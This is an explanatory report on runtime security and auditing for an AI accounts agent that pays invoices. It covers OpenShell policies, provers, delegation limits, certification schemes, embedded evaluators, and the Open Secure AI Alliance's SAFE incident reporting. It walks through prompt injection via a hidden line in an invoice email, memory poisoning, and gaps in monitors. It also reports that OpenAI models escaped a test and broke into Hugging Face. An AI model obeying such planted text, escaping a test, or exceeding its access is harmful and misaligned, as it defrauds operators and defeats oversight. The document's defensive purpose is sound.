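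### A policy for the accounts agent

Suppose the company's email, business records and payments each have a web service. A request to a web service has a method and a path. GET asks for information, POST submits something new and PUT replaces what is there. The path names the item, such as a supplier's bank account. Using the fields in NVIDIA's schema, and leaving out the agent's connection to its own model, the network rules could look like this:

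```yaml
version: 1
network_policies:
  accounts_agent:
    endpoints:
      - host: mail.company.example
        port: 443
        protocol: rest
        enforcement: enforce
        access: read-only
      - host: records.company.example
        port: 443
        protocol: rest
        enforcement: enforce
        rules:
          - allow: {method: GET, path: "/**"}
          - allow: {method: POST, path: "/change-requests"}
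      - host: payments.company.example
        port: 443
        protocol: rest
        enforcement: enforce
        rules:
          - allow: {method: POST, path: "/pay-invoice"}
    binaries:
      - path: /usr/bin/accounts-agent
```

The last line names the only program that may use these connections. OpenShell blocks anything the policy does not permit, so the policy doesn't need a list of forbidden websites.

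| Request | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read this week's emails | Allow | The agent has read access to mail |
| Look up a purchase order | Allow | GET requests to the records service match a rule |
| Pay an invoice to the account on file | Allow | The payment path matches a rule |
| Replace a supplier's account number | Refuse | No rule permits PUT on the records service |
| Report that a supplier has announced new bank details | Send to a person | The agent may add a case to an employee's queue |
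| Upload the supplier list to an unknown website | Refuse | The website is not in the policy |
| Email the supplier a question | Refuse | The agent may read mail but not send it |

With these rules, if the model follows the hidden line in the invoice email and the agent tries to replace the account number, the supervisor blocks the change. The agent then pays the €18,400 to the real supplier's account. But when a supplier really has changed banks, the agent may send money to a closed account unless it holds the invoice until an employee has dealt with the change.

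The protection also depends on how the company built its payment service. As of May 2026, OpenShell's rules for ordinary web requests could match the method, path and query parameters, but not an amount or account number in the body of the request. The example works because the agent submits only an invoice number, and the payment service looks up the amount and account itself. If the agent could supply an account number, the supervisor would allow the request whether the money was going to the supplier or a thief, because the path would be the same. The payment service would also have to enforce any spending limit. This fits NVIDIA's requirement that high-impact actions be checked by the system that performs them.

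The policy blocks violations only when it is set to "enforce". The alternative setting, "audit", records violations but lets the requests through. It is useful for trying out a new policy, but a company that forgot to switch back to "enforce" would record a theft without stopping it.

NVIDIA's *Use Policy Advisor* describes an OpenShell feature, off by default, that lets an agent draft a new rule after being refused access. A developer outside the sandbox then approves or rejects the rule. The agent may explain why it requested the access, but the approval applies only to the rule. Other products involve users more directly. NVIDIA's *Network Policies* describes a live prompt for requests to unlisted destinations in NemoClaw, a package that includes OpenShell. Salesforce has connected OpenShell to Slack, its workplace chat service, so that users can approve requests for more permissions there.

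Once a developer has approved a rule that lets the agent replace bank details, the agent can do so again next week, in response to a different email, without asking. The employee's queue is better for rare and risky actions because each decision covers a single case.

### What a proof about a policy establishes

NVIDIA concedes that infrastructure enforcement is not infallible, because a policy can be wrong by one word. Suppose the company had given the agent the "read-write" preset on the records service instead of listing the permitted requests. That preset includes PUT, so the supervisor would allow the agent to change a supplier's bank account.

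OpenShell's policy prover looks for such mistakes. The operator sets a boundary, such as a rule that no request from the agent may replace bank details. The prover turns the policy and the boundary into logical formulas and searches for a request that the policy permits but the boundary forbids. With the "read-write" mistake, it could report a PUT request to one supplier's bank-account page. If no such request exists, the prover has shown that everything the policy permits lies within the boundary.

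A proof is much stronger than a test because it covers every request the formulas can describe, including ones nobody thought of, whereas a tester who sends 1,000 requests learns only about those. *add native Rust policy prover with Z3 solver* (zredlined, 2026) describes a version of the prover that used Z3, a program that solves logical constraints, to check whether a policy lets data leave the sandbox and whether it lets the agent write somewhere the operator meant it only to read.

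The result applies only to what the formulas include. NVIDIA's description limits the prover to "modeled permissions", and the model may not match the real service. By convention a GET request only reads data, but a badly built records service might change data in response to one. The prover would report the policy as safe even though it allowed such a request. In April 2026, zredlined's roadmap still listed permissions for Slack and similar services, for agent tools and for several agents working together as future work.

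A proof also relies on the operator to set the boundary. If the company forgets to forbid changes to bank details, the prover can correctly find that a policy stays within bounds even though it allows them. A proof about the policy also does not show that the supervisor's code applies it correctly, that the kernel has no flaws or that an invoice is genuine. The prover supplies part of the proof that Anderson's panel wanted, for a small but important piece of the system. Under NVIDIA's own rules, a security claim should state the paths it covers, its assumptions and its exclusions.

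Who reviews the result also matters. NVIDIA says the prover gives evidence to "human and AI reviewers". Even if that evidence is good, a model again makes the final decision if a company lets an AI reviewer approve new permissions on its own.

### Keeping untrusted text out of the plan

The accounts policy limits what a hijacked agent can do but does not stop the hijacking. CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, aims to prevent it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) explains that CaMeL derives both the sequence of steps and the movement of data from the user's trusted request, so untrusted text cannot redirect them.

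Under this approach, the system would set the accounts agent's plan before the agent opened any email. Given the request "Pay the invoices that arrived this week", it might plan to collect the emails, extract each invoice number, compare each invoice with its order and pay those that match. The emails can supply details for these steps but cannot add new ones. The system would not follow the hidden instruction to change bank details, because the plan has no step for doing so.

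The attacker can still try to put a false value in a blank. For example, an email might lead the system to extract the number of another open invoice, which the company would then pay early. The data therefore needs separate checks, such as rules on where each value may come from and which tools may use it.

Fixing the plan in advance also makes the agent less useful, because some tasks require reading to find out what to do. If an employee asks the agent to "deal with whatever the supplier needs", the instructions are in the supplier's email, which the system must not obey. The agent may also run into trouble if the supplier sends a credit note instead of an invoice and the plan has no branch for it. The agent then has to stop and ask, or the company has to let outside text influence the plan and accept some of the original risk.

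A fair comparison therefore has to measure completed tasks as well as blocked attacks. AgentDojo, a benchmark of email, banking and travel tasks with planted instructions, can measure both. Tallam also wants evaluations to treat safety and usefulness as joint goals, since an agent that refuses every task would score perfectly on safety.

### Sequences, delegation and stages

OpenShell's policy for the accounts agent judges each request on its own, but some harm comes from permitted actions in the wrong order. Paying an invoice, for example, is safe only after someone has confirmed the new bank details. Rule languages let developers write such conditions and check them while the agent runs. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) review several in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*. They report that AgentSpec, a small language for run-time rules,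 prevented over 90% of unsafe runs by code-writing agents while adding little computation. Agent-C expresses rules about order as logical constraints and followed them perfectly on retail and airline benchmarks.

These results cover only the rules that developers had written. If nobody wrote the rule "phone before paying a new account", the system would not enforce it. AgentSpec's figure also means up to one unsafe run in ten got through, which may be acceptable for code that a colleague will review but not for payments.

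Tallam's five-plane architecture uses more of the agent's history in its decisions. A "reasoning plane", which is not the agent's model, evaluates the intended action. Four other planes, for network, identity, endpoint and data, carry out the decision using the company's existing security tools. The reasoning plane can intervene at seven points, from when a plan is formed to when the record is written. It can allow, refuse or pause an action, escalate it to a person, narrow the agent's permissions, modify the request, defer the action until a condition holds, or roll it back.

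The design also keeps track of who delegated the task. A finance manager may read records, make payments and change bank details. The manager passes the first two powers to a planning agent, which passes only the power to read records to a helper that opens emails. Tallam calculates the helper's authority as the intersection of the permissions along the chain:

{read, pay, change details} ∩ {read, pay} ∩ {read} = {read}

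The helper has no power to pay anyone, so the hidden line cannot make it do so, however persuasive the line is. This partly solves the "confused deputy" problem, in which someone with little authority tricks a more powerful program into using its authority for them. The helper could still report false information to the planning agent, which can make payments.

The reasoning plane can also keep a record of what happened earlier in a session. An agent that has read a confidential contract might lose permission to send messages outside the company for the rest of the session, even messages it could have sent before reading the contract.

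The evidence for this approach is still thin. Tallam built the architecture's decision-making core, which restricted delegated authority correctly in every trial and took less than ten microseconds per decision. The trials suggest that such checks need not slow an agent down, but they do not show how often attackers would get round the checks or how often the checks would block honest employees' work. The architecture's four main safety properties rest on structural arguments rather than formal proofs, and Tallam leaves a full test with live agents to future work.

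Bensalem and colleagues make the bolder claim that safe deployment requires at least three layers, because the facts needed to judge an action become available at different times. In their example, a care-home robot is instructed to visit three rooms before 15:00 without disturbing anyone's rest. One layer can check whether the plan follows the instructions and the rules before the robot sets off. Another layer can detect that Room 15 is closed for a medical procedure, but only from observations of the environment. The last layer can check the robot's speed and distance from people only while it is moving.

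Each layer has a contract to deliver its guarantee with a stated probability if its assumptions hold, and that guarantee becomes an assumption of the next layer. The overall probability of safety is the probability that the plan is sound, times the probability that the situation is suitable given a sound plan, times the probability of safe execution given both.

Designers often will not know those conditional probabilities, but they can still calculate a lower bound on the probability that all three guarantees hold by adding the three separate probabilities and subtracting two. If each guarantee holds 99% of the time, all three hold at least 97% of the time, whether or not the failures are related. The bound falls to 70% when each holds 90% of the time, and at 60% each it is negative and therefore uninformative.

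The argument is stronger for three stages of checking than for three separate products. Bensalem and colleagues accept that one component could do all the checking if it recreated the three stages internally, but they think this would hide the boundaries between them. The last stage also matters more for a moving robot than for a bank transfer, because there is often little left to correct once a transfer has been sent.

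Estimating the probabilities is harder. Bensalem and colleagues call it an open question because an agent's runs are not independent samples from a stable environment. A layer that handled 99% of last year's supplier emails correctly may do much worse on an email written to defeat it, and the 97% figure would not apply to that email.

### Permitted actions and corrupted memory

Some attacks use only actions that the policy permits. Suppose a dishonest supplier sends an inflated invoice with a hidden line telling the agent to treat it as matched. The agent pays through the permitted path to an account on file, as the policy requires. NVIDIA lists this kind of gap among the common failures of agent systems, because a permitted interface can move data or trigger effects its owner never intended.

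The company can close this gap by having the payment service compare the invoice with the purchase order, so that the decision depends on a fixed calculation rather than on the model. This works wherever the right answer depends on facts in a database, but not for an agent that advises customers or writes to suppliers, where a permitted message may be harmful because of its meaning. Classifiers and human reviewers have to check for that kind of harm.

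The security company Trend Micro made a related criticism of OpenShell in March 2026. The company argued that if an agent sent stolen data to an approved destination, OpenShell would record the theft as approved traffic. Trend Micro was most concerned about the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools and to other agents, because OpenShell did not examine the content of messages between agents.

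The criticism is now partly out of date. NVIDIA says the supervisor can inspect MCP traffic when an operator configures it to, and can allow reads while blocking writes. But recognising a write request is easier than detecting whether a poisoned document prompted it. Tallam's delegation chain helps by limiting what the receiving agent may do on the sender's behalf, though a false message can still cause harm within those limits.

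Memory makes such attacks harder to trace. An email in March could cause the accounts agent to save a note that one supplier's invoices no longer need matching. In April the agent reads the note as part of its own records and pays an inflated invoice. Trend Micro warns that the original email may have disappeared from the logs by then. It said that NemoClaw offered no defence against this.

NVIDIA's August rules partly address this by treating memory as untrusted, so a saved note can never give the agent a new permission. The note could not unlock the supplier's bank details, but it could still influence every choice the agent makes within its existing permissions for as long as the agent keeps it. The company could delete notes after each task, but then the agent would learn nothing about its suppliers. Alternatively, it could record the source of every note and prevent anything derived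 from an outside email from affecting payments. A rule that covers only the current session would miss the March email.

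## The case for relying only on independently audited controls

Suppose the seller of the accounts agent promises that notes saved from outside emails can never affect a payment. The buyer cannot inspect the agent's memory code, and a demonstration with three harmless emails would look the same whether or not the promise was true. Supporters of independent audits therefore argue that, until an outsider has checked such a promise, an operator should not give the agent any power that would be dangerous if the promise were false.

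The argument applies even if sellers are honest. For example, an operator who left NVIDIA's runtime on its May 2026 default setting could sincerely report file isolation that one of the operator's machines lacked. People also tend to test their own controls against failures they have already thought of.

Outsiders can also notice when a conclusion is right but the evidence for it is poor. In February 2026 Anthropic argued in a risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed with the conclusion but thought the report did not adequately support it. The report relied partly on a small staff survey, in which Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". METR agreed largely because of evidence from outside the report, including its own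 tests of the model.

A company that relies only on independently audited controls can still run unaudited ones, as long as its decisions don't depend on them. For example, it can run an unaudited classifier on its suppliers' emails, but it should not count on that classifier when deciding whether an AI agent may pay invoices without approval.

### What makes a control auditable

An auditor needs a precise claim, a stated scope, evidence, a test that someone else can repeat and a named person who is responsible. Many descriptions of AI products include none of these.

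| Element | Hard to audit | Auditable |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The agent is protected against prompt injection | The agent cannot change a supplier's bank details |
| Scope | Our platform | This version of the agent, with this policy file, connected to the live records service |
| Evidence | A security policy document | The policy file, its history of changes and the log of refused requests |
| Test | We test regularly | The auditor sends change requests from inside the sandbox, and the supervisor must refuse them all |
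| Responsible person | The security team | The finance manager, who must approve every change to the policy |

The claim in the right-hand column is much narrower than the one on the left. The agent could still pay an inflated invoice, but the buyer now knows which dangers the control does and doesn't cover.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) applies the same idea to companies that develop frontier models. Apollo, which studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers, wants evaluators to try to verify or falsify specific safety claims and publish the results. Similarly, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, thinks evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

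### Turning a norm into a control

Most organisations start with broad norms, such as "access must be authorised and auditable". Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, sets out a method for turning them into something a machine can enforce. The designer first extracts the objective from a standard or company policy, then rewrites it as seven items:

κ = ⟨a, x, r, φ, δ, ε, o⟩

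The norm "people must approve large payments", with a threshold of €5,000, applies to the €18,400 invoice. The actor *a* is the accounts agent, the action *x* is a payment and the protected resource *r* is the company's bank account. The condition *φ* is that the amount exceeds €5,000, and the decision *δ* is to escalate to a person. The evidence *ε* is a record of who approved the payment and when, and the owner *o* is the finance manager.

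Next, the designer asks whether software can enforce the rule while the agent runs. Koch looks for six features: harm that must be prevented in advance, facts a machine can observe in time, a crisp rule, little need for judgement, mistakes that are hard to undo, and a clear record of the outcome. The payment rule does well on all six. A rule that the agent must rank suppliers fairly is much less suitable, because fairness needs judgement and is often visible only across many decisions. Koch would handle fairness through the design of the ranking, periodic audits and human review of exceptions.

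The last two steps assign the control to a layer (governance, design, runtime or later assurance) and specify its evidence and owner. An auditor can then review the controls one at a time.

Koch illustrates the method with a purchasing agent but has not tested it on a live system. The method also makes it tempting to replace a difficult norm with an easy rule. A company could turn "rank suppliers fairly" into "give no supplier more than 30% of orders", pass every audit of that rule and still treat small suppliers badly. Koch therefore wants evaluations to check whether a control preserves the meaning of the original norm.

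### A log that reveals later edits

Auditors usually arrive after the event, and anyone who can edit the log can edit their evidence. A tamper-evident log makes such edits detectable. It uses a hash function, a calculation that turns any data into a short code. The same data always produces the same code, and with a good function nobody has a practical way to find different data with the same code. The system calculates each new code from the new record and the previous code:

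hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ)

Here *rᵢ* is the new record, *hᵢ₋₁* is the previous code and *H* is the hash function. Each code therefore depends on every earlier record.

In a toy version, the code starts at zero. For each payment, the system multiplies the previous code by 7, adds the amount in euros and keeps the last three digits.

| Payment | Original amount | Original code | Edited amount | New code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
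| First | €18,400 | 400 | €18,900 | 900 |
| Second | €2,150 | 950 | €2,150 | 450 |
| Third | €960 | 610 | €960 | 110 |

Editing the first payment changes all three codes. But an insider who controls the log can simply recalculate them and leave a chain that looks perfect. The protection comes from giving recent codes to someone else. If the auditor received the code 610 on the evening of the third payment, the edited log's 110 gives the insider away. (The toy function would miss an edit of exactly €1,000. A real one, such as SHA-256, produces a 256-bit code and has no such easy gap.)

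The chain cannot show events that the system never recorded, so if the agent can reach the payment service by a route that skips the logger, the log will be consistent but incomplete. The auditor can look for gaps by comparing the log with the bank's statement, which the company cannot edit. The chain also preserves false records. If a thief approves a payment from the finance manager's unlocked laptop, the log will permanently record the manager as the approver. A true record that a guardrail ran also does not show that the guardrail made the right decision.

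### Process audits and performance tests

A process audit checks whether an organisation assesses risks, assigns responsibility, investigates incidents and keeps records, while a performance test checks how the system behaves when someone attacks it or gives it a difficult task. A company can pass either one and fail the other. Koch notes that an organisation can satisfy a governance framework while its agent lacks meaningful runtime controls.

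ToolSafe, a guardrail that checks an agent's steps, reduced harmful tool calls under attack by 65% on average, according to Koch's review of the research. A process auditor could correctly confirm that a company had installed such a guardrail, documented it and trained staff to use it, even though about a third of the harmful calls would still go through.

Performance tests have limits of their own, even with a perfect score. Suppose an auditor sends the accounts agent 300 emails with planted instructions and it resists every one. If the agent's true failure rate were *p*, and the trials were independent, the chance of 300 clean results would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The highest failure rate that the auditor cannot rule out at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

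p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

So the agent could still fail about 1% of the time. This limit is roughly three divided by the number of clean trials, so lowering it to one failure in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials. If the agent had failed once in the 300 trials, the limit would have been about 1.6%.

Independent trials are hard to arrange. The auditor may have written 30 basic attacks and reworded each one ten times. If the agent's response depends only on the basic attack, the auditor has only 30 independent trials, and the limit rises to about 9.5%.

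An attacker who adapts is a bigger problem. The 1% limit describes the average over emails like the auditor's, but a thief looks for one that works, rewording each email based on what happened to the last. A successful wording may then work repeatedly at every company that uses the same agent. No number of clean trials from a fixed collection can rule this out. For adaptive attacks, it is more useful to know who tried, what access they had and how long they spent, which is why the hours in Anthropic's jailbreak tests were worth reporting.

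Auditing deterministic controls takes less sampling. An auditor can read the rule that blocks changes to bank details, run a prover on it and then test whether the supervisor applies it. This is another reason to put the most dangerous permissions behind simple rules.

### Four schemes compared

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for how organisations manage AI. Certification bodies issue certificates, and accreditation bodies check the certifiers. A separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the certifiers' competence and consistency (ISO/IEC, 2025). The US accreditation body ANAB granted its first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 in September 2024, according to the auditing firm Sensiba.

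Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025* is the first edition of the annual count of ISO certificates to include ISO/IEC 42001. It reports more than 3.28 million valid accredited certificates across all the standards surveyed. The three largest standards, for quality, environmental management and workplace safety, account for about 2.95 million. The remaining 330,000 or so cover ISO/IEC 42001 and every other standard in the survey.

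The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix is a more detailed catalogue of controls for AI providers and their customers. The alliance runs STAR, a public registry where providers can publish either self-assessments or outside certifications, so a listing alone does not show that an outsider checked anything. STAR also accepts ISO/IEC 42001 certificates and, since June 2026, AIUC-1 certificates (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026).

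NIST's control overlays adapt its general catalogue of security controls to particular uses of AI, including single agents and groups of agents. They give an auditor something specific to check, but NIST does not certify products against them.

AIUC-1 is the scheme that best fits the accounts agent's problems because it certifies agents rather than organisations. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup, launched it in 2025. It has more than 50 controls for risks such as prompt injection and unauthorised actions. According to Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI agents for audit work, AIUC-1 certification involves thousands of adversarial scenarios based on real incidents.

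| Scheme | What it examines | Who certifies | Certificates | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's management of AI | Accredited certification bodies | Part of the 330,000 or so outside the three largest ISO standards | Published in 2023, with rules for certifiers since 2025 |
| AI Controls Matrix | A provider's controls | The provider itself or an outside assessor | Entries in the STAR registry | Released in 2025 and in use in STAR |
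| NIST control overlays | Security controls for particular uses of AI | Nobody | None | Proposed in August 2025, with drafts for one use at a time |
| AIUC-1 | A particular agent | AIUC, with auditors it accredits | Holders include Fieldguide and the customer-service company Ada | Launched in 2025, with quarterly tests and annual audits |

Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) describes the certification process, which typically takes four to eight weeks. AIUC looks for gaps in a company's controls, helps the company close them and then attacks its agent in tests. Schellman, the first authorised auditor, reviews the evidence and decides whether the agent conforms to the standard.

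In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security specialist Lenny Zeltser worries about the number of roles AIUC plays. It writes the rules, runs the tests, issues the certificates, accredits the auditors and sells insurance for certified agents. A vendor seeking certification also picks its own auditor and decides which agent to submit. Zeltser compares this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them.

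AIUC's founders reply that the company would lose money on insurance if it certified unsafe agents. That incentive is real, but its strength depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears and which losses the policies cover. An insurer also has little reason to worry about harm that nobody can claim for.

Zeltser considers an AIUC-1 report useful evidence and advises buyers to check which tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered. A certificate for the accounts agent would probably cover the seller's product with the seller's settings, so it would not show whether the buyer had mistakenly given the agent the "read-write" preset. The buyer would need a separate audit of its own policy and payment service.

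### Evaluators inside AI companies

Operators and their auditors rarely see how a developer trained a model or uses unreleased models internally. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model come too late for some of the worst risks, because a model can cause harm inside the company long before release. These tests also don't check the procedures around the model, such as whether the company monitors it everywhere it runs.

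In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and compared them to supervisors who work inside banks. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported on 13 October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, out of concern for trade secrets.

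Two days later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive such access. The six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. It can require narrow redactions. The company's other evaluators, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, get less access and more limited rights to publish.

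One of two assessments METR published on 5 November covered Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, in which Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, but that Anthropic added, "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

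METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR based this judgement partly on the private version of the Risk Report and on other data the public could not see.

In the other assessment, METR estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times (summarised in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). One benchmark index gave 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

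Outsiders cannot fully check this estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers speed up. METR could freely state its main conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence missing, but readers must still trust its judgement about evidence they cannot see. That is better than trusting Anthropic's judgement of its own work, but not as good as a test that others can repeat.

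OpenAI followed on 16 November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine their own alignment, their successors' alignment, or the controls on them. They will look at training, evaluations and internal use, and ask whether the models' reasoning would reveal such attempts. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work as essential. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the nonprofit Transluce describes a narrower, six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception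 and manipulation.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that access within an agreed scope falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. An evaluator who can look only where the developer has agreed may correctly report that everything there works and still miss a problem elsewhere.

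### Cost, secrecy and box-ticking

Good audits take a lot of skilled work. METR's assessment of Anthropic covered one question and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks. METR took no payment, so donors in effect paid for checking a very large company. Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 can cost a mid-sized business hundreds of thousands of dollars. Few of the companies that want an agent to pay their invoices could commission audits like these.

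The best reply is that operators can share the work of auditing. If 5,000 operators use the same version of a runtime, one thorough audit of its supervisor can serve all of them. Each operator then needs to check only its own settings and connections, and an automated prover can do much of that with little effort. This is a strong argument for common reference architectures.

A company can safely show an auditor its fixed payment rules, but a developer has better reasons to hide a classifier's training examples, which could help attackers, or details of its research methods, which could help competitors. A reasonable compromise is to let evaluators see everything but publish only part of it, as long as they can disclose that something is missing and whether their findings depend on it. METR had the right to disclose both. Letting the developer veto publication would be much worse, because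 the public would see only the reports the developer liked and could not tell a suppressed report from one that nobody had written.

Older schemes provide good evidence for the complaint about box-ticking. Zeltser notes that auditors compete for repeat business and that promises of "fast and easy" audits have damaged the credibility of SOC 2, a common audit of software companies' controls. In some of AIUC-1's categories, documents alone can satisfy a requirement. Auditors could reduce the problem by choosing their own test cases, publishing miss rates and false alarm rates, and stating exactly which version they tested. Readers could then distinguish a demanding audit from an easy one, which they cannot do from a certificate alone.

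Critics also question whether the evaluators are independent enough. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR.

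Since Gyges wrote in September, METR has published findings unfavorable to Anthropic, which counts against the suspicion that METR would be lenient with the company. The point about authority still holds, because Anthropic could end the arrangement, and only a law requiring audits would remove that choice.

Relying only on audited controls could also make operators slower to fix them. If someone finds a flaw in the runtime and the supplier releases a repair the next day, a strict operator would keep running the audited version, with its known flaw, until auditors had checked the repair. The operator could instead install the repair at once and require approval for every payment until the audit is done.

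## Open standards or legal duties as the route to universal use

A wholesaler with twelve employees can connect an AI agent to its bank account today without an audit or a secure runtime, even if nobody on staff has heard of either. Some people expect free code and shared standards to reach such companies fastest, by making the safe option cheap and convenient. Others think these companies will take precautions only if the law makes someone liable for omitting them.

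### The case for open code and shared interfaces

Even when the software for a control is free, installing it takes work, and shared interfaces remove much of that work. Suppose eight different runtimes have to enforce permissions on 50 business services, such as email and payments. If every pair needs its own connector, developers have to write 400. With a common format, each runtime and each service needs only one adapter, 58 in total, and a new payment service works with all eight runtimes as soon as it has its adapter.

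The industry analyst Kerravala (2026), in *Open Secure AI Alliance Expands at Black Hat*, writes that technologies scale much faster when they are open and interoperable. The examples given are networking, internet telephony and mobile phones, all products that people wanted anyway. Rival AI companies share interfaces when each of them gains. PYMNTS's *Linux Foundation Says New Organization Brings Open Governance to Agentic AI* describes a foundation to which Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block contributed agent standards and tools, with Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business among its leading members. A company can sell more agents by making them compatible with everyone's tools, but if it stops them leaking suppliers' bank details, the benefit goes mostly to the suppliers.

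Openness also appeals to defenders because nobody else can switch off or filter a tool they run themselves. In July 2026 an attacker, later found to be a pair of OpenAI models that had escaped from a test, broke into Hugging Face. The company tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the work. It then turned to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, according to SiliconANGLE's *Tech industry leaders join to form Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026).

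### The Open Secure AI Alliance

NVIDIA launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July 2026, six days after OpenAI disclosed its models' part in the attack. StorageReview listed about three dozen founders besides NVIDIA, including Microsoft, IBM, Cisco and Hugging Face, though other counts range from about two dozen to nearly 40. By 4 August the alliance had more than 120 members, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were not among them.

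On 2 September NVIDIA handed the alliance to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, so that no single vendor would control it. Goodtech's *NVIDIA confie son alliance de sécurité IA à la Linux Foundation* (2026) still put membership at more than 120 that month, when Canonical, which develops the Ubuntu operating system, joined. The Stack reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were still not members at the handover. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said the company stayed out because people could turn open-weight models into weapons, and had called for safety testing of all models to be required by law.

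NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* lists the code that members have contributed, and several pieces would suit the accounts agent. Amazon's Cedar is a language for writing permission rules that software can enforce and analyse. Okta is developing examples of how an agent in an OpenShell sandbox can prove its identity to business applications. Microsoft's RAMPART turns an incident into a test that developers can rerun whenever the software changes. Uber's ADR, which covers more than 200,000 agent sessions a day at the company, reconstructs the chain from prompt to tool call to outcome. This would help an investigator trace a bad payment back to a line of white text in an email.

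Parts of the catalogue, such as NeMo Guardrails (2023), are older than the alliance. The tools listed also may not fit together. Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* comes closer to a reference architecture. It divides an agent system into seven parts, from the model down to hardware identity, and puts enforcement at the system that an action would affect. But in September it described each part in only one line, which is too little to build from.

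The membership figure is weak evidence of use. The alliance invites members to contribute tools, work on standards and help shape guidance for regulators, and a bank can do all three without running any of the tools on its own agents.

### What happens to an incident under SAFE

The alliance's most ambitious proposal is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a system for reporting AI security incidents. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Red Hat wrote the first draft, and the Linux Foundation published it for comment on 4 August.

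The draft seeks members from among AI developers, operators, cloud and tool providers, independent researchers and organisations that run critical infrastructure. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would have to report an AI system that accesses or exploits someone else's system without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission. They would also have to report certain near misses. The duty would apply regardless of intent, even if a company's model had treated a real system as a simulation.

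Suppose the accounts agent finds a password in an email and uses it to log in to a supplier's system. Its operator would preserve the prompts, tool calls, permissions and credentials involved, then work through these deadlines:

| Deadline | What the operator does | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Gives notice of the incident | The supplier and any other affected organisation |
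| 72 hours | Gives notice of a credible data exposure | Customers |
| Four business days | Files an initial confidential report | SAFE |
| 30 days | Publishes a preliminary factual report, where appropriate | The public |
| 90 days | Reports on the repair | SAFE and others, as appropriate |

Cybersecurity Dive adds that the 30-day report would be subject to security, legal and investigative constraints, so a company would have considerable room to disclose less or nothing.

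SAFE would then analyse the reports, look for controls that fail repeatedly and recommend improvements. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) proposes reusable tests, machine-readable policies, detection rules and reference configurations. This work could be very useful to a reference architecture. For example, if three companies reported that a saved note had corrupted their agents' payments, the alliance could write one rule against it and ship it switched on for everyone.

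The proposal also calls for independent governance in which no single vendor or part of the industry controls the findings. Government agencies could attend only as "non-controlling observers".

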